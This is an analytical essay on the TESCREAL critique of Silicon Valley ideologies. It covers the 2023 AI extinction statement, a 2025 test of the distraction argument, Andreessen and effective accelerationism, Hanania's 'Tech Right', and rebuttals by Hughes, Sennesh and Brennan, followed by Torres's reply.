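The May statement had an even wider range of signatories, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock, the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, whose careers all lie well outside the seven movements. The security specialist Bruce Schneier also signed, and explained his views two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023). He expected to see new dangers long before they arrived, and worried mainly about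 AI and robots that act directly on the physical world, where one flaw can expose every machine of the same type. He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

The organisers denied asking anyone to choose between present and future harms. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misuse and misinformation as immediate risks that governments must address alongside the threat of extinction. A critic could fairly answer that the signed statement mentions only extinction.

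### A philosophical test in 2025

Two years later, seven academics examined the critics' case in more detail. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews. The paper tests the distraction argument, with Gebru's RightsCon remarks among its examples, but it doesn't test the TESCREAL critique as a whole because none of the three arguments concerns ideology. Its second author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. That affiliation is relevant, but it doesn't refute the paper, just as the institute's longtermism didn't refute the pause letter.

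In Swoboda and colleagues' version of the distraction argument, talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they push for self-regulation, helps companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, the researchers ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

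Swoboda and colleagues find largely unsupported the claims that warnings of extinction drove investment in AI and distracted politicians from its present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Politicians also continued to address present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some real trade-offs, since work such as removing bias from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

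Their evidence is stronger against the claim that present harms have dropped off the agenda than against the claim that these harms would have received more attention without the warnings. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the two appeals, and a handful of American laws is weak evidence of it. The paper also relies heavily on one blogger's analysis of search trends, policy and funding. Researchers have since tested more directly how such warnings affect individual readers.

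The other two arguments also conclude that extinction needs less special attention. One is that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as greed and carelessness, so society should work on those. Swoboda and colleagues reply that finding out which failings matter most may require studying extreme scenarios. The second is that humanity will have many chances to stop before a superintelligent AI could threaten it, the simplest being not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues agree that the best chance comes before anyone builds such a system, and they treat the pause letter as an attempt to take that chance. No leading laboratory paused, and they doubt that companies unable to agree on a six-month pause in 2023 would show more restraint once the profits and dangers were larger.

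## Marc Andreessen and others who adopted the label

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called himself a TESCREAList before most newspaper readers had seen the word. Torres reported in the June 2023 Truthdig essay that Andreessen's Twitter profile had "for a while" read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". Torres had introduced the acronym to a wider public on 13 March and the essay appeared on 15 June, so Andreessen almost certainly added the word between those dates. The past tense suggests that he had also removed it by then, but Torres gives no exact dates. Torres also wrote that "AI accelerationist" appeared next to "TESCREAList", but the quoted line does not contain that term, so the profile may have had more than one version.

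Andreessen does not seem to have explained the word publicly. He may have meant it as a joke at the critics' expense, but the evidence for that is thin. "Cyberpunk activist" sounds playful, but "embracer of variance" resurfaced that October, apparently in earnest, in his *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he says he believes in "embracing variance, in increasing interestingness". He could also have been teasing his critics while agreeing with their description. A saved copy of Wikipedia's *Marc Andreessen* records that he has described himself as a "tescrealist", which matches what he wrote but does not show whether he meant it.

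Whatever Andreessen thought of the label, at the time he held some of the beliefs it covers. In an essay dated 6 June, Andreessen (2023) described AI as a technology that people own and control, and dismissed killer robots as something out of films. Torres quotes him as hoping that AI would help with everything "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel", and as calling its development a moral obligation.

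### Effective accelerationism

No other well-known accelerationist appears to have adopted the label "TESCREAList". Accelerationists already had their own name, effective accelerationism or e/acc, a mocking reference to effective altruism. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account in The New Atlantis, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 in what he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then he had about 67,000 followers, according to Studio Dirt.

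Verdon bases e/acc on thermodynamics. Torres set out the reasoning that month in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The universe is moving towards maximum entropy, or disorder.
2. Life arose because living things speed this up, by turning usable energy into unusable energy. Verdon takes this step from a speculative theory by the physicist Jeremy England.
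3. Intelligent creatures do it better than simple ones, companies and markets do it better still, and a civilisation spread across galaxies would do it best of all.
4. People should therefore go along with the "will of the universe" and climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy.
5. AGI is probably the best way to climb it, so people should build AGI as fast as they can.

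Torres doubts that Verdon has understood England's work, and objects that a theory about what the universe does cannot establish what anyone ought to do. That objection seems right. Entropy will also increase whatever people build, so it is hard to see why they would need to help increase it.

In practice, accelerationists want companies to develop AI quickly and release it openly, so that many competing systems keep one another in check, and they want governments to stay out of it. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or nearly zero. He and another founder, who posts as Bayeslord, have nevertheless said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord calls "reliability engineering".

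A person can want all of this without having any view about entropy. The New Atlantis attributes e/acc's popularity mainly to a reaction against years of public criticism of the technology industry, and notes that many of the technologists it attracted do not work on AI. They included Andreessen; Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator; and co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. Some of them put "e/acc" in their profiles. An early e/acc website declared "no affinity for biological humans", but having the tag in a profile is weak evidence that someone agrees with that statement.

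Gebru was hostile to the movement as well. She called its members "absolutely bonkers" and complained of their "fanaticism + god complex".

### The manifesto

Andreessen published his manifesto on 16 October 2023. In it he calls himself and his allies Techno-Optimists. He argues that growth has only three sources, which are population, natural resources and technology, and that only technology can last, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources run out. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from Nick Land, the British philosopher behind the older accelerationism. From Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, he takes the "Law of Accelerating Returns", according to which each technological advance speeds up the next. Andreessen defines accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology forward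 to keep this process going.

The passage on AI drew the most criticism. Andreessen writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also thinks the planet is badly underpopulated, and imagines 50 billion people or more as humanity settles other planets.

The ideologies behind the first four letters of the acronym fit this document fairly well. Andreessen wants people to form "symbiotic relationships with machines", expects an "intelligence takeoff" and hopes to carry life to the stars. Torres compares the murder charge to the Extropians' "proactionary principle", which holds that people should count the harm done by not inventing something. The other three, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, fit badly. Andreessen does not use longtermist arithmetic, and he lists "existential risk" among his enemies. He also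 denies being a utopian and claims to share the economist Thomas Sowell's "Constrained Vision", which means taking people as they are and testing ideas in practice, although a plan to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity" does not easily fit that description.

Whether Andreessen was right to call himself a TESCREAList therefore depends on which of Torres's definitions he had in mind. He probably does not endorse most or all of the seven ideologies, but he clearly has links to more than one of them.

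When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Fortune (2023) described Andreessen's posts about it as an "I told you so" in the language of e/acc. By December he had dropped the critics' TESCREAL label from his profile but kept "e/acc", his own side's term.

### Hanania and the "Tech Right"

Unlike Andreessen, the political commentator Richard Hanania discussed the critics' analysis at length but rejected their label in his 2023 essay *Understanding the Tech Right*. He is rude about Gebru and Torres but finds them "generally correct that there's something very interesting happening in tech". He writes that the ideology as its critics describe it is "not too far off from my worldview", but he renames it the Tech Right because the acronym "sounds horrible to my ears".

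Hanania's agreement bears on the most disputed part of the critique, the link to eugenics, to which effective altruists usually object. He writes approvingly that the Tech Right accepts inequality and believes that biology strongly influences how individuals and groups turn out. These are close to the attitudes that Gebru and Torres say survive in the movements. However, Hanania was not a neutral observer of Silicon Valley opinion. *Why Does This Racist Keep Getting Silicon Valley Money?* (Heer, 2023), published in The Nation in August 2023, examined his racist writing and his backing from the technology industry. John Ganz, another hostile critic, noted in Unpopular Front's *Blood and the Machine* that Hanania had borrowed the "unfortunate acronym".

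Hanania also changed what the label refers to. His Tech Right consists of people such as Musk, Thiel, Andreessen and the investor David Sacks, along with Republican donors like the Oracle founder Larry Ellison, who share a dislike of the left, support for markets and enthusiasm for technology. AGI has little to do with this grouping. Hanania says that worrying about existential risk isn't inherently right-wing, and that some of the Tech Right think the "doomers" have a good argument. An effective altruist who votes Democrat and gives to malaria charities belongs to the TESCREAL bundle but not to the Tech Right. Troy, who was hostile where Hanania was friendly, had made a similar substitution in The Washington Spectator when he explained TESCREAL as Silicon Valley's turn to the right. Both writers turned a theory about the origins of AGI into one about party politics.

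His evidence that the ideology is influential is weak. When he polled his readers about their jobs, technology was by far the most common field, although he had never worked in it and rarely wrote about it. The poll suggests that some people in technology like his politics, but it cannot show how many do or whether they hold the other beliefs in the bundle.

Hanania wanted a better name because, he argued, naming a phenomenon gives it power, and so far the "anti-TESCREAL crowd" had been the main people telling a comprehensive story about this one. His term, "Tech Right," caught on. RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) says he apparently coined it and applies it to the executives who backed Donald Trump in 2024. In *The Catturd to Silicon Valley Billionaire Pipeline Must Be Broken* (2024), Hanania recalls hoping that the Tech Right would make conservatives smarter and explains why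 he had become less confident.

### A family quarrel or a real disagreement

Torres argues that e/acc belongs to the bundle, and compares its fight with effective altruism to a family dispute. In the December 2023 essay, Torres writes that on a map of ideologies five feet square, effective altruism and e/acc would be about an inch apart, and AI ethics would be three feet from both.

The essay also describes differences between the two beyond danger and regulation. Longtermists want to maximise value, such as the total amount of pleasant experience, whereas Verdon wants to maximise the use of energy. But Torres thinks their shared vision of the future matters more, and points to other parallels. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, warns against technological stagnation in much the same terms as Verdon. Verdon says e/acc "adds pinches of cosmism", named his company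 Extropic, and has conceded that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things". Torres would still not add a letter for e/acc to the acronym, arguing that accelerationists and doomers are two variants of one movement.

Some of the best evidence for kinship between the movements comes from the people involved. Giulio Prisco, a cosmist, called e/acc a new instance of the spirit that cosmism shares with the Extropians. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during Altman's absence, wrote that he was a "doomer" and also "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. Like the label in Andreessen's profile, "doomer" is an opponents' word, but Shear accepted it and explained in the same sentence what he meant by it.

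Brennan accepts part of this argument, saying that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. The term "liberal democracy" describes what the two parties share well, but it would not help anyone decide how to vote.

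By 2026 Brennan was putting the objection more strongly. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Brennan says that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to dismantle the asteroid belt and make people immortal. "That seems like an important disagreement to me," Brennan said. This is in tension with Brennan's earlier essay, which listed a belief that the future will soon get very strange among the assumptions Andreessen and Yudkowsky share. The manifesto can support either description. Andreessen's examples of how AI could save lives are ordinary, such as preventing car crashes and pandemics, but he also expects it to raise human capabilities to "unimagined heights".

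How close people are on Torres's map depends on whether it compares their visions of the far future or their views on building AGI. Andreessen and Yudkowsky have similar visions of the far future, but on whether anyone should be building AGI now, Yudkowsky is close to Gebru and Torres and far from Andreessen. For a legislator deciding whether to restrict AI, the disagreement about building it matters more, and on that question Brennan's objection is the stronger argument.

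### "Apocalypse cult"

In April 2026, on the day someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, Andreessen blamed AI safety advocates, posting that the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. He added a photograph of Charles Manson. Safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, according to Religion News Service. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Tan also blamed an ideology "backed by billions", and treated it as entirely foreign to his own circle.

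Andreessen had held this opinion for years. A forum post from around July 2023, *Marc Andreessen on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Be Hugely Beneficial*, summarises an interview in which he argued that people predicting doom from AI met all the criteria for an apocalyptic cult, including the advocacy of violence. The post appeared within weeks of Torres's report on his profile. So if he meant "TESCREAList" seriously, he was probably not aligning himself with Yudkowsky, and the profile line is poor evidence that the two camps share an identity.

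Andreessen's hostility is consistent with Torres's claim that the camps share beliefs and a history. Torres told Religion News Service that "family disputes can be vicious". Brennan, interviewed for the same article, granted that rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen partly because their views resemble his, much as Lutherans most dislike a different kind of Lutheran. But the family comparison fits almost any behaviour. Torres could also have cited friendliness from Andreessen as evidence of kinship, so his hostility is only weak evidence for it.

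Both critics of the TESCREAL bundle and people within it have used the word "cult". Gebru compared Yudkowsky's circle to a cult in April 2023, around the time Andreessen was calling himself a TESCREAList.

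## Two rebuttals from transhumanist and effective altruist writers

Torres later singled out two rebuttals of the TESCREAL critique as gross misunderstandings. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, published on 12 June 2023, the left-wing futurists James Hughes and Eli Sennesh mainly attack how the critics reason about groups. Brennan, writing in June 2024 in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, mainly attacks what the label leads readers to believe about individuals.

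### The charge of conspiracy

Hughes, a sociologist, runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he and Bostrom founded in 2004. The institute calls itself technoprogressive, which roughly means that it favours human enhancement but wants governments to regulate it and everyone to have access to it. Hughes and Sennesh were therefore defending a movement that Hughes had helped to build, though they were not defending the billionaires in it.

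Hughes and Sennesh use "conspiracy theory" to mean a style of analysis that they think has a long history and always misleads. In their account, Gebru and Torres describe a worldwide network of companies, universities and non-profits committed to a toxic set of ideologies, then try to connect anyone who holds one of these ideas with eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. Hughes and Sennesh also quote a blogger who calls the TESCREAL label an excuse for lazy scholarship because it lets a critic condemn a whole group for one member's opinions.

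Their more substantial objection is political. They argue that the seven philosophies contain mutually exclusive tenets, and that each has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. Their own position belongs to such a wing. An Extropian who wants the state to leave inventors alone and a socialist who wants public hospitals to offer enhancement to everyone are both transhumanists, but they want incompatible policies.

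Hughes and Sennesh accept some of the criticism of the ideologies and much of the criticism of the technology elite. But they object that wholesale condemnation discourages people from thinking about the future just when they need to decide what to do about new technologies. They want a left futurism that would correct the flaws in these philosophies and offer a "liberatory vision".

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, later gave the Culture novels by the socialist writer Iain M. Banks as an example of such a vision. In the novels, benevolent AIs run a society without racial or gender hierarchy, and citizens routinely use genetic modification. The commenter did not think this made transhumanism harmless, pointing out that many leftists in the 1930s supported eugenics and that left-wing utopias can be dangerous too.

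Hughes and Sennesh returned to the acronym in July 2025 on the politics podcast Bungacast, which released the interview to non-subscribers that November as *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). The programme notes link to their 2023 essay and begin with the question of what is wrong with "TESCREAL". The other, broader questions cover the limits of "bourgeois futurism", possible alternatives, and whether technology is really advancing quickly.

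One of the questions is why it is wrong to worry about future transhumanism when people need to grapple with today's technologies. If the question reflects the guests' opinion, they turned the distraction argument against the critics, whom they saw as neglecting present technology by worrying about posthumans.

### Whether the word fits

Some effective altruists objected to the 2023 essay. The person who shared it on the forum thought it was too harsh on both effective altruism and longtermism, and one commenter accused Hughes and Sennesh of using the word "conspiracy" in bad faith. The commenter agreed that including cosmism was a stretch but thought the other links between the movements were obvious, since all the labels fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The commenter conceded that TESCREAL's critics might be exaggerating, or blurring liberal eugenics with the violent kind, but argued that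 every political movement loosely puts its opponents into unflattering categories and that doing so is not a conspiracy theory.

The same commenter cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as evidence of support for liberal eugenics, claiming that it has a whole chapter on selective breeding. Another reader checked and found one paragraph, in which Bostrom writes that such a programme would face major moral and political hurdles and would probably take many generations. The chapter is about five ways superintelligence might arise, not whether anyone should want it.

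The commenter was right that the TESCREAL critique is not a conspiracy theory in the ordinary sense. A conspiracy theory explains events by a secret agreement among a few people to do harm. Gebru and Torres rely on published manifestos, shared offices and known donations, and their account does not require Yudkowsky and Andreessen to have agreed on a plan.

Torres makes a similar defence in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, an article written after the journal paper. Torres calls the charge "risible" because the acronym describes which ideologies produced Silicon Valley's worldview. Torres also says that Hughes and Sennesh had only a few social media posts to go on, because they wrote before either critic had published anything about TESCREAL or given a talk explaining it.

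That is not quite accurate. Torres's Salon article, which used the acronym throughout, had appeared the day before the rebuttal, and Gebru had been giving her talk on AGI and eugenics since February. But Hughes and Sennesh were judging an argument that Torres and Gebru had not yet set out in full. Torres's long essay in Truthdig came out three days after the rebuttal, and the journal paper ten months after it.

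Some versions of the critique do come close to conspiracy theory. Six weeks before Hughes and Sennesh published, Troy had told readers to check the TESCREAL ideologies for alignment with Putin's agenda. Torres's later writing has a different weakness common in conspiracy theories, in that it leaves little room for contrary evidence. Torres claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many do not use the word because the belief is too common there to need a name. Torres also warns readers not to let TESCREALists "fool" them into seeing a large gulf between the communities. People therefore count as evidence for the theory whether or not they call themselves transhumanists, which makes this part of it hard to test, although it still does not involve a secret plot.

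### Brennan's objections

Brennan posted the Asterisk essay to the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 June 2024. Brennan concedes more in it than the title suggests, agreeing that opponents such as Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions. Brennan also thinks people in these circles often fail to notice those assumptions because they mostly talk to each other, and that the label can help a confused outsider. The essay adds that more people who did not grow up on science fiction should have a say in the future. Brennan calls people in these circles "TESCREALists" throughout, despite doubting whether the word is informative.

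#### Premises and beliefs

The main objection is that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. Brennan writes that an effective altruist can find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. A forum commenter from Washington, D.C., agreed that the description did not match the effective altruists they knew, and jokingly wondered whether the ones in San Francisco were all "weirdos".

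Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar complaint in a December 2024 podcast interview, *The Deep Lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka (TBC episode)*. "I've never in my life met a cosmist," he said, adding that he was apparently great friends with them.

Cosmism is the part of the acronym that people question most often. Brennan calls it a near-synonym of Extropianism, whereas Torres calls it nearly identical to longtermism. If either is right, the C adds little to a description of what people believe. Torres keeps it for a historical reason, which is that Yudkowsky hired the cosmist Goertzel to work at his Singularity Institute. That hire could matter to the history of AGI even if Habryka has never met a cosmist.

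Some transhumanists wanted to know how many people hold the whole set of TESCREAL beliefs. Sirius, a writer who describes himself as a longtime associate of transhumanism, asked Torres about this in an interview for the magazine Mindplex. He also planned to poll the magazine's readers and veterans of the transhumanist scene. Such a poll would be better evidence than anyone's impression of their acquaintances, though its respondents would be people who already read about AGI.

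#### Thought experiments

Brennan also argues that Torres reads thought experiments as plans. Torres criticises Bostrom for arguing that a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs the certain deaths of many living people, and Yudkowsky for claiming that torturing one person is better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely discuss such cases, like whether to save one child or ten embryos from a burning building, to find where people's intuitions conflict with their stated principles.

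According to Brennan, people in these movements talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become monstrous. Brennan admits that they have no principled way of choosing where to stop, and that the question makes everyone uncomfortable.

Brennan cites work by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel showing that professional ethicists mostly ignore ethical philosophy outside the classroom. Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of its conclusions, and Brennan agrees that this is the source of the danger. It therefore matters which conclusions they have acted on. Brennan points out that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, has consistently advised against harmful jobs. Torres's example of an "evil" employer that effective altruists recommend is the trading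 firm Jane Street, which Brennan considers useless at worst.

Bankman-Fried, who worked at Jane Street before founding FTX, is the obvious counterexample. Brennan answers that every large movement includes some people who do evil, and that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud.

The forum's readers disagreed about this. One argued that Bankman-Fried had been a respected figure, not a stray extremist on a message board, and probably would not have committed the fraud if effective altruism had not existed. Another saw little difference between his psychology and that of Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud without any such philosophy. A third thought some of his late decisions made no sense even for someone who cared only about expected value, and concluded that ideology explained little. The condemnation shows that the movement did not approve of fraud, but its ideas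 may still have contributed to this one.

Brennan denies that AI safety advocates are betting on tiny probabilities. People who reorganise their lives around the danger generally expect advanced AI well before 2100. Longtermist philosophers do discuss "Pascal's mugging", the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can justify almost any sacrifice, but they generally treat it as a paradox and try to resolve it.

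Brennan concludes that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts, such as whether AI might kill everyone within 30 years, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." This is overstated, as Brennan's own example shows. Brennan says that if Ord is right that climate change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing human extinction, most people should perhaps give it a bit more priority, while a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Both would be working from the same facts, so the difference comes entirely from their philosophy.

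#### Ordinary advocacy

Brennan lists activities that Torres presents as worrying, including fundraising, taking part in governments and the United Nations, advising people on how to talk to journalists, and avoiding needless controversy. Brennan argues that these are not signs of extremism because all social movements do them. This is a good answer to a complaint about sinister methods, but a critic can still object to a movement's aims or wealth.

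Torres has received death threats, which Brennan condemns. But Brennan says that people also send death threats over films they dislike, and that no respected thinker in effective altruism, transhumanism, rationalism or longtermism supports harassment.

Torres also objects to Yudkowsky's proposal for a treaty that would allow military strikes on rogue AI projects, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that governments already weigh that risk against other dangers, as NATO countries did when they helped Ukraine. Torres too supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce it without some threat of force, which is a fair challenge to anyone who wants a worldwide ban on AGI.

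#### The costs of a halt

Brennan ends the essay by discussing what Torres wants instead. In 2021 Torres called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and in another article for an end to economic growth. Brennan describes the benefits that could be lost. For most of history only half of all children lived to 15, whereas 96% do now. Premature babies and many disabled people depend on machines to stay alive. Solar power has improved greatly since Torres wrote, and is among the best hopes for fighting climate change, which Torres accuses longtermists of neglecting.

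Brennan considers a milder reading, that Torres only wants to avoid unusually dangerous technologies, and adds that Bostrom had this idea first. Brennan then sets this reading aside and concludes that Torres's critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress".

Here Brennan does roughly what the essay accuses Torres of doing, which is treating a writer's most sweeping statement as a plan. The harms of a general halt are a strong reason to oppose one, but a weak objection to the recommendation in Gebru and Torres's paper, which is to stop trying to build AGI and make systems for defined tasks. That recommendation would let hospitals keep their ventilators. Brennan says in a footnote that the essay is mostly about Torres, and one forum commenter thought the essay would work less well against other people who use the label.

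#### The missing reply on eugenics

The essay does not discuss the eugenics claim, although the word "eugenics" is in the subtitle of Gebru and Torres's paper. Brennan explained on the forum that a passage about it had been cut "for flow" and was now on Brennan's blog. One commenter guessed that the argument was about longtermists spending money on privileged people instead of the global poor, but withdrew the guess after another reader explained that the main issue was transhumanism and the wish to enhance children's abilities through genetic engineering.

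The same reader suggested that part of the quarrel comes from academic culture, because mildly "eugenic" views of this kind are common among analytic philosophers but seem to horrify many people in other humanities departments.

Another forum essay responded to the critics by tracing the origins of their own ideas. Its author argues that Gebru and Torres's talk of millenarianism echoes religious thought from the early and mid twentieth century, and ultimately Catholic and royalist Anglican polemics against Calvinism. The author calls this inheritance "R9PRESENTATIONALism", an acronym for 23 labels, and discusses it further in *The Great Idolatry*. One reader asked whether the essay was satire, while another found the acronym absurd but the intellectual history serious and interesting.

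Whether or not it is satire, the essay illustrates the risk of judging people by where their ideas came from. One of the 23 labels is "natalist", but Torres wants lower birth rates.

### Torres's answer to sceptics

Torres cross-posted *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* to LessWrong, where many readers belong to one of the movements it criticises. The article opens at an imaginary Silicon Valley party with 17 guests, whom Torres based on real people, including Altman, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The guests disagree about whether machines should replace humanity, merge with it or leave it alone. But they agree that someone should eventually build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that conscious posthumans of some kind should spread through the universe. Because Torres chose the guests, their agreement is not evidence that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley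 thinks the same way.

The history is much better evidence. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement and founded the Singularity Summit with Thiel. The conference helped popularise the idea of superintelligence, and DeepMind got early funding from Thiel through it. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had earlier worked for Goertzel and suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him.

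Torres now presents the acronym as the answer to two questions. The first is which ideologies a full explanation of the race to build superintelligence has to mention. Torres says all seven, and challenges "TESCREAL deniers", naming the philosopher Seth Lazar, to explain the race without them. Lazar's criticism of the framework as polemical appears in Religion News Service. The second question is which ideologies endorse a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that people ought to create one or more posthuman species.

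Torres's challenge to Lazar does not show that the seven movements share an ideology. All seven contributed to the race, which is a reason to include them in its history. But a full explanation of the race would also have to mention graphics chips, venture capital and decades of university research, and nobody would conclude from this that chip designers and professors share an ideology. Torres's other question addresses more directly whether the movements' members believe the same things.

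Torres then considers why people in Silicon Valley dislike the word "TESCREAL". Some regard it as a term of abuse, which Torres says "isn't entirely inaccurate", because Gebru and Torres introduced it for people they considered dangerous and deeply problematic. Others dislike the two of them, or their politics, and do not want to cite them.

Torres attributes most of the remaining resistance to misunderstanding. Torres says that the two authors have never claimed that all TESCREALists are the same, and that the movements' members exaggerate minor disagreements, which Torres calls the narcissism of small differences. Torres sees only one important difference even between Yudkowsky and Verdon, which is that Yudkowsky wants to ensure that superintelligence will share human values before anyone builds it.

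Some of the comments on the article were more precise than the published rebuttals. One reader asked why Torres did not just say "posthumanist". Torres replied that the word already has another meaning in academic work, but conceded that "TESCREAL" is strange and needs explaining. Another reader proposed "transhumanist" as an existing word that fits, and suspected that Torres preferred a new one because it could carry accusations of racism and sexism from the start. This reader also complained that the article gave plenty of sources for the posthuman visions but none for those accusations.

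A third reader doubted that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and guessed 5–10% of adults there and under 20% of people who work for technology companies. Neither the reader nor Torres supported their figures with a survey. Someone else mentioned a group of Twitter users who had reclaimed the insult by calling themselves "LGBTESCREAL".

### Which objections Torres meets

Torres's posthuman test answers much of Brennan's complaint about lumping people together. Someone who gives to malaria charities and has no wish to create posthumans is not a TESCREAList under this definition, although Torres says that Gebru may see it differently. Torres had already excluded effective altruists who care only about poverty or animal welfare in an FAQ published around the time Brennan's essay reached the forum. Torres also denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one of the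 letters is a TESCREAList. But the journal paper, then less than two months old, had applied the word to people who appear to endorse any of the seven ideologies, so Brennan had described the earlier usage fairly.

The new definition also weakens the case for using the acronym to describe people. If one belief decides whom the label covers, "transhumanist" would work nearly as well, as the LessWrong reader suggested. The acronym is still useful as a summary of the history.

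Hughes and Sennesh's point about progressive wings remains unanswered. Torres describes the core of the bundle as a libertarian version of transhumanism and says that many TESCREALists are on the political right. A socialist who hopes for posthumans under democratic control would pass the posthuman test but reject the core. Torres could exclude such people or drop the word "libertarian", but does neither.

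The objection about thought experiments also applies here. To show that Yudkowsky's views are close to Verdon's, Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about one another and have fun. The remark is some evidence of his values, but it is hypothetical. Torres uses it to call him "pro-extinctionist" even though Yudkowsky campaigns against building superintelligence now because he expects it to kill everyone.

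Torres does not discuss ordinary advocacy or the drawbacks of halting technology in this article, and refers readers to a separate rebuttal of Brennan. The article also does not address why the worldview is dangerous, which is the part of Torres's case that Brennan disputes most.

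## News features and film from late 2023 to 2026

Brennan's Asterisk essay was partly a reaction to the publicity around the TESCREAL concept. Brennan wrote in June 2024 that the concept was "beginning to go mainstream" and gave two examples, one of them a Scientific American essay by the British science fiction novelist Charles Stross. Most of the early articles had applied the label to both technology billionaires and people who fear AI, but Stross wrote only about the billionaires.

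Two events in the autumn of 2023 had made that easier. In October Andreessen published his manifesto, which gave critics a long statement of a very rich man's beliefs. Four days later, Jag Bhalla and Nathan Robinson wrote in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs that it was a "perfect example" of the TESCREAL ideologies. In November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, and commentators explained the episode as a fight between doomers and accelerationists. The headline of a Le Monde column on 30 November said that the doomers had lost a battle, and the column repeated Gebru's comparison of the conflict to a "secular religion selling AGI enabled utopia and apocalypse".

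Some coverage still targeted safety advocates. Three days before Le Monde's column, the Canadian business news site The Logic published "Doom, Inc.", a special report on the well-funded movement behind fear of AI. That December, Torres complained in Truthdig that the popular press, with a few exceptions, had said very little about the accelerationists, although Altman's return had given them a burst of momentum.

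### Stross and the science fiction argument

In *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, published in Scientific American on 20 December 2023, Stross argues that billionaires who try to build the science fiction they read when young also adopt its old assumptions. He discusses Musk, Jeff Bezos, Thiel, Mark Zuckerberg and Andreessen, who together have more than half a trillion dollars to spend on such projects. They grew up on a kind of American science fiction that goes back to Hugo Gernsback, who started the magazine Amazing Stories in 1926, and his rival John W. Campbell, whom Stross calls racist and sexist. Gernsback's and Campbell's magazines combined the dream of getting rich with faith in technical solutions and a taste for colonising frontiers. Later authors were entertainers and recycled this material because their readers liked it. Stross compares this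 to training a language model on the output of earlier language models.

Stross calls the resulting outlook TESCREAL and credits Gebru and Torres with the warning. He accepts a mild form of the claim that the seven beliefs are a bundle, calling them "separate but overlapping", and a strong form of the claim that they are a religion, calling the whole "essentially a theological program" that makes its high priests rich. He also accepts the eugenics claim but explains the link differently. Gebru and Torres trace the ideas from Galton through Julian Huxley to the transhumanists, whereas Stross thinks the billionaires absorbed them from science fiction, where he says eugenics was pervasive until the 1980s.

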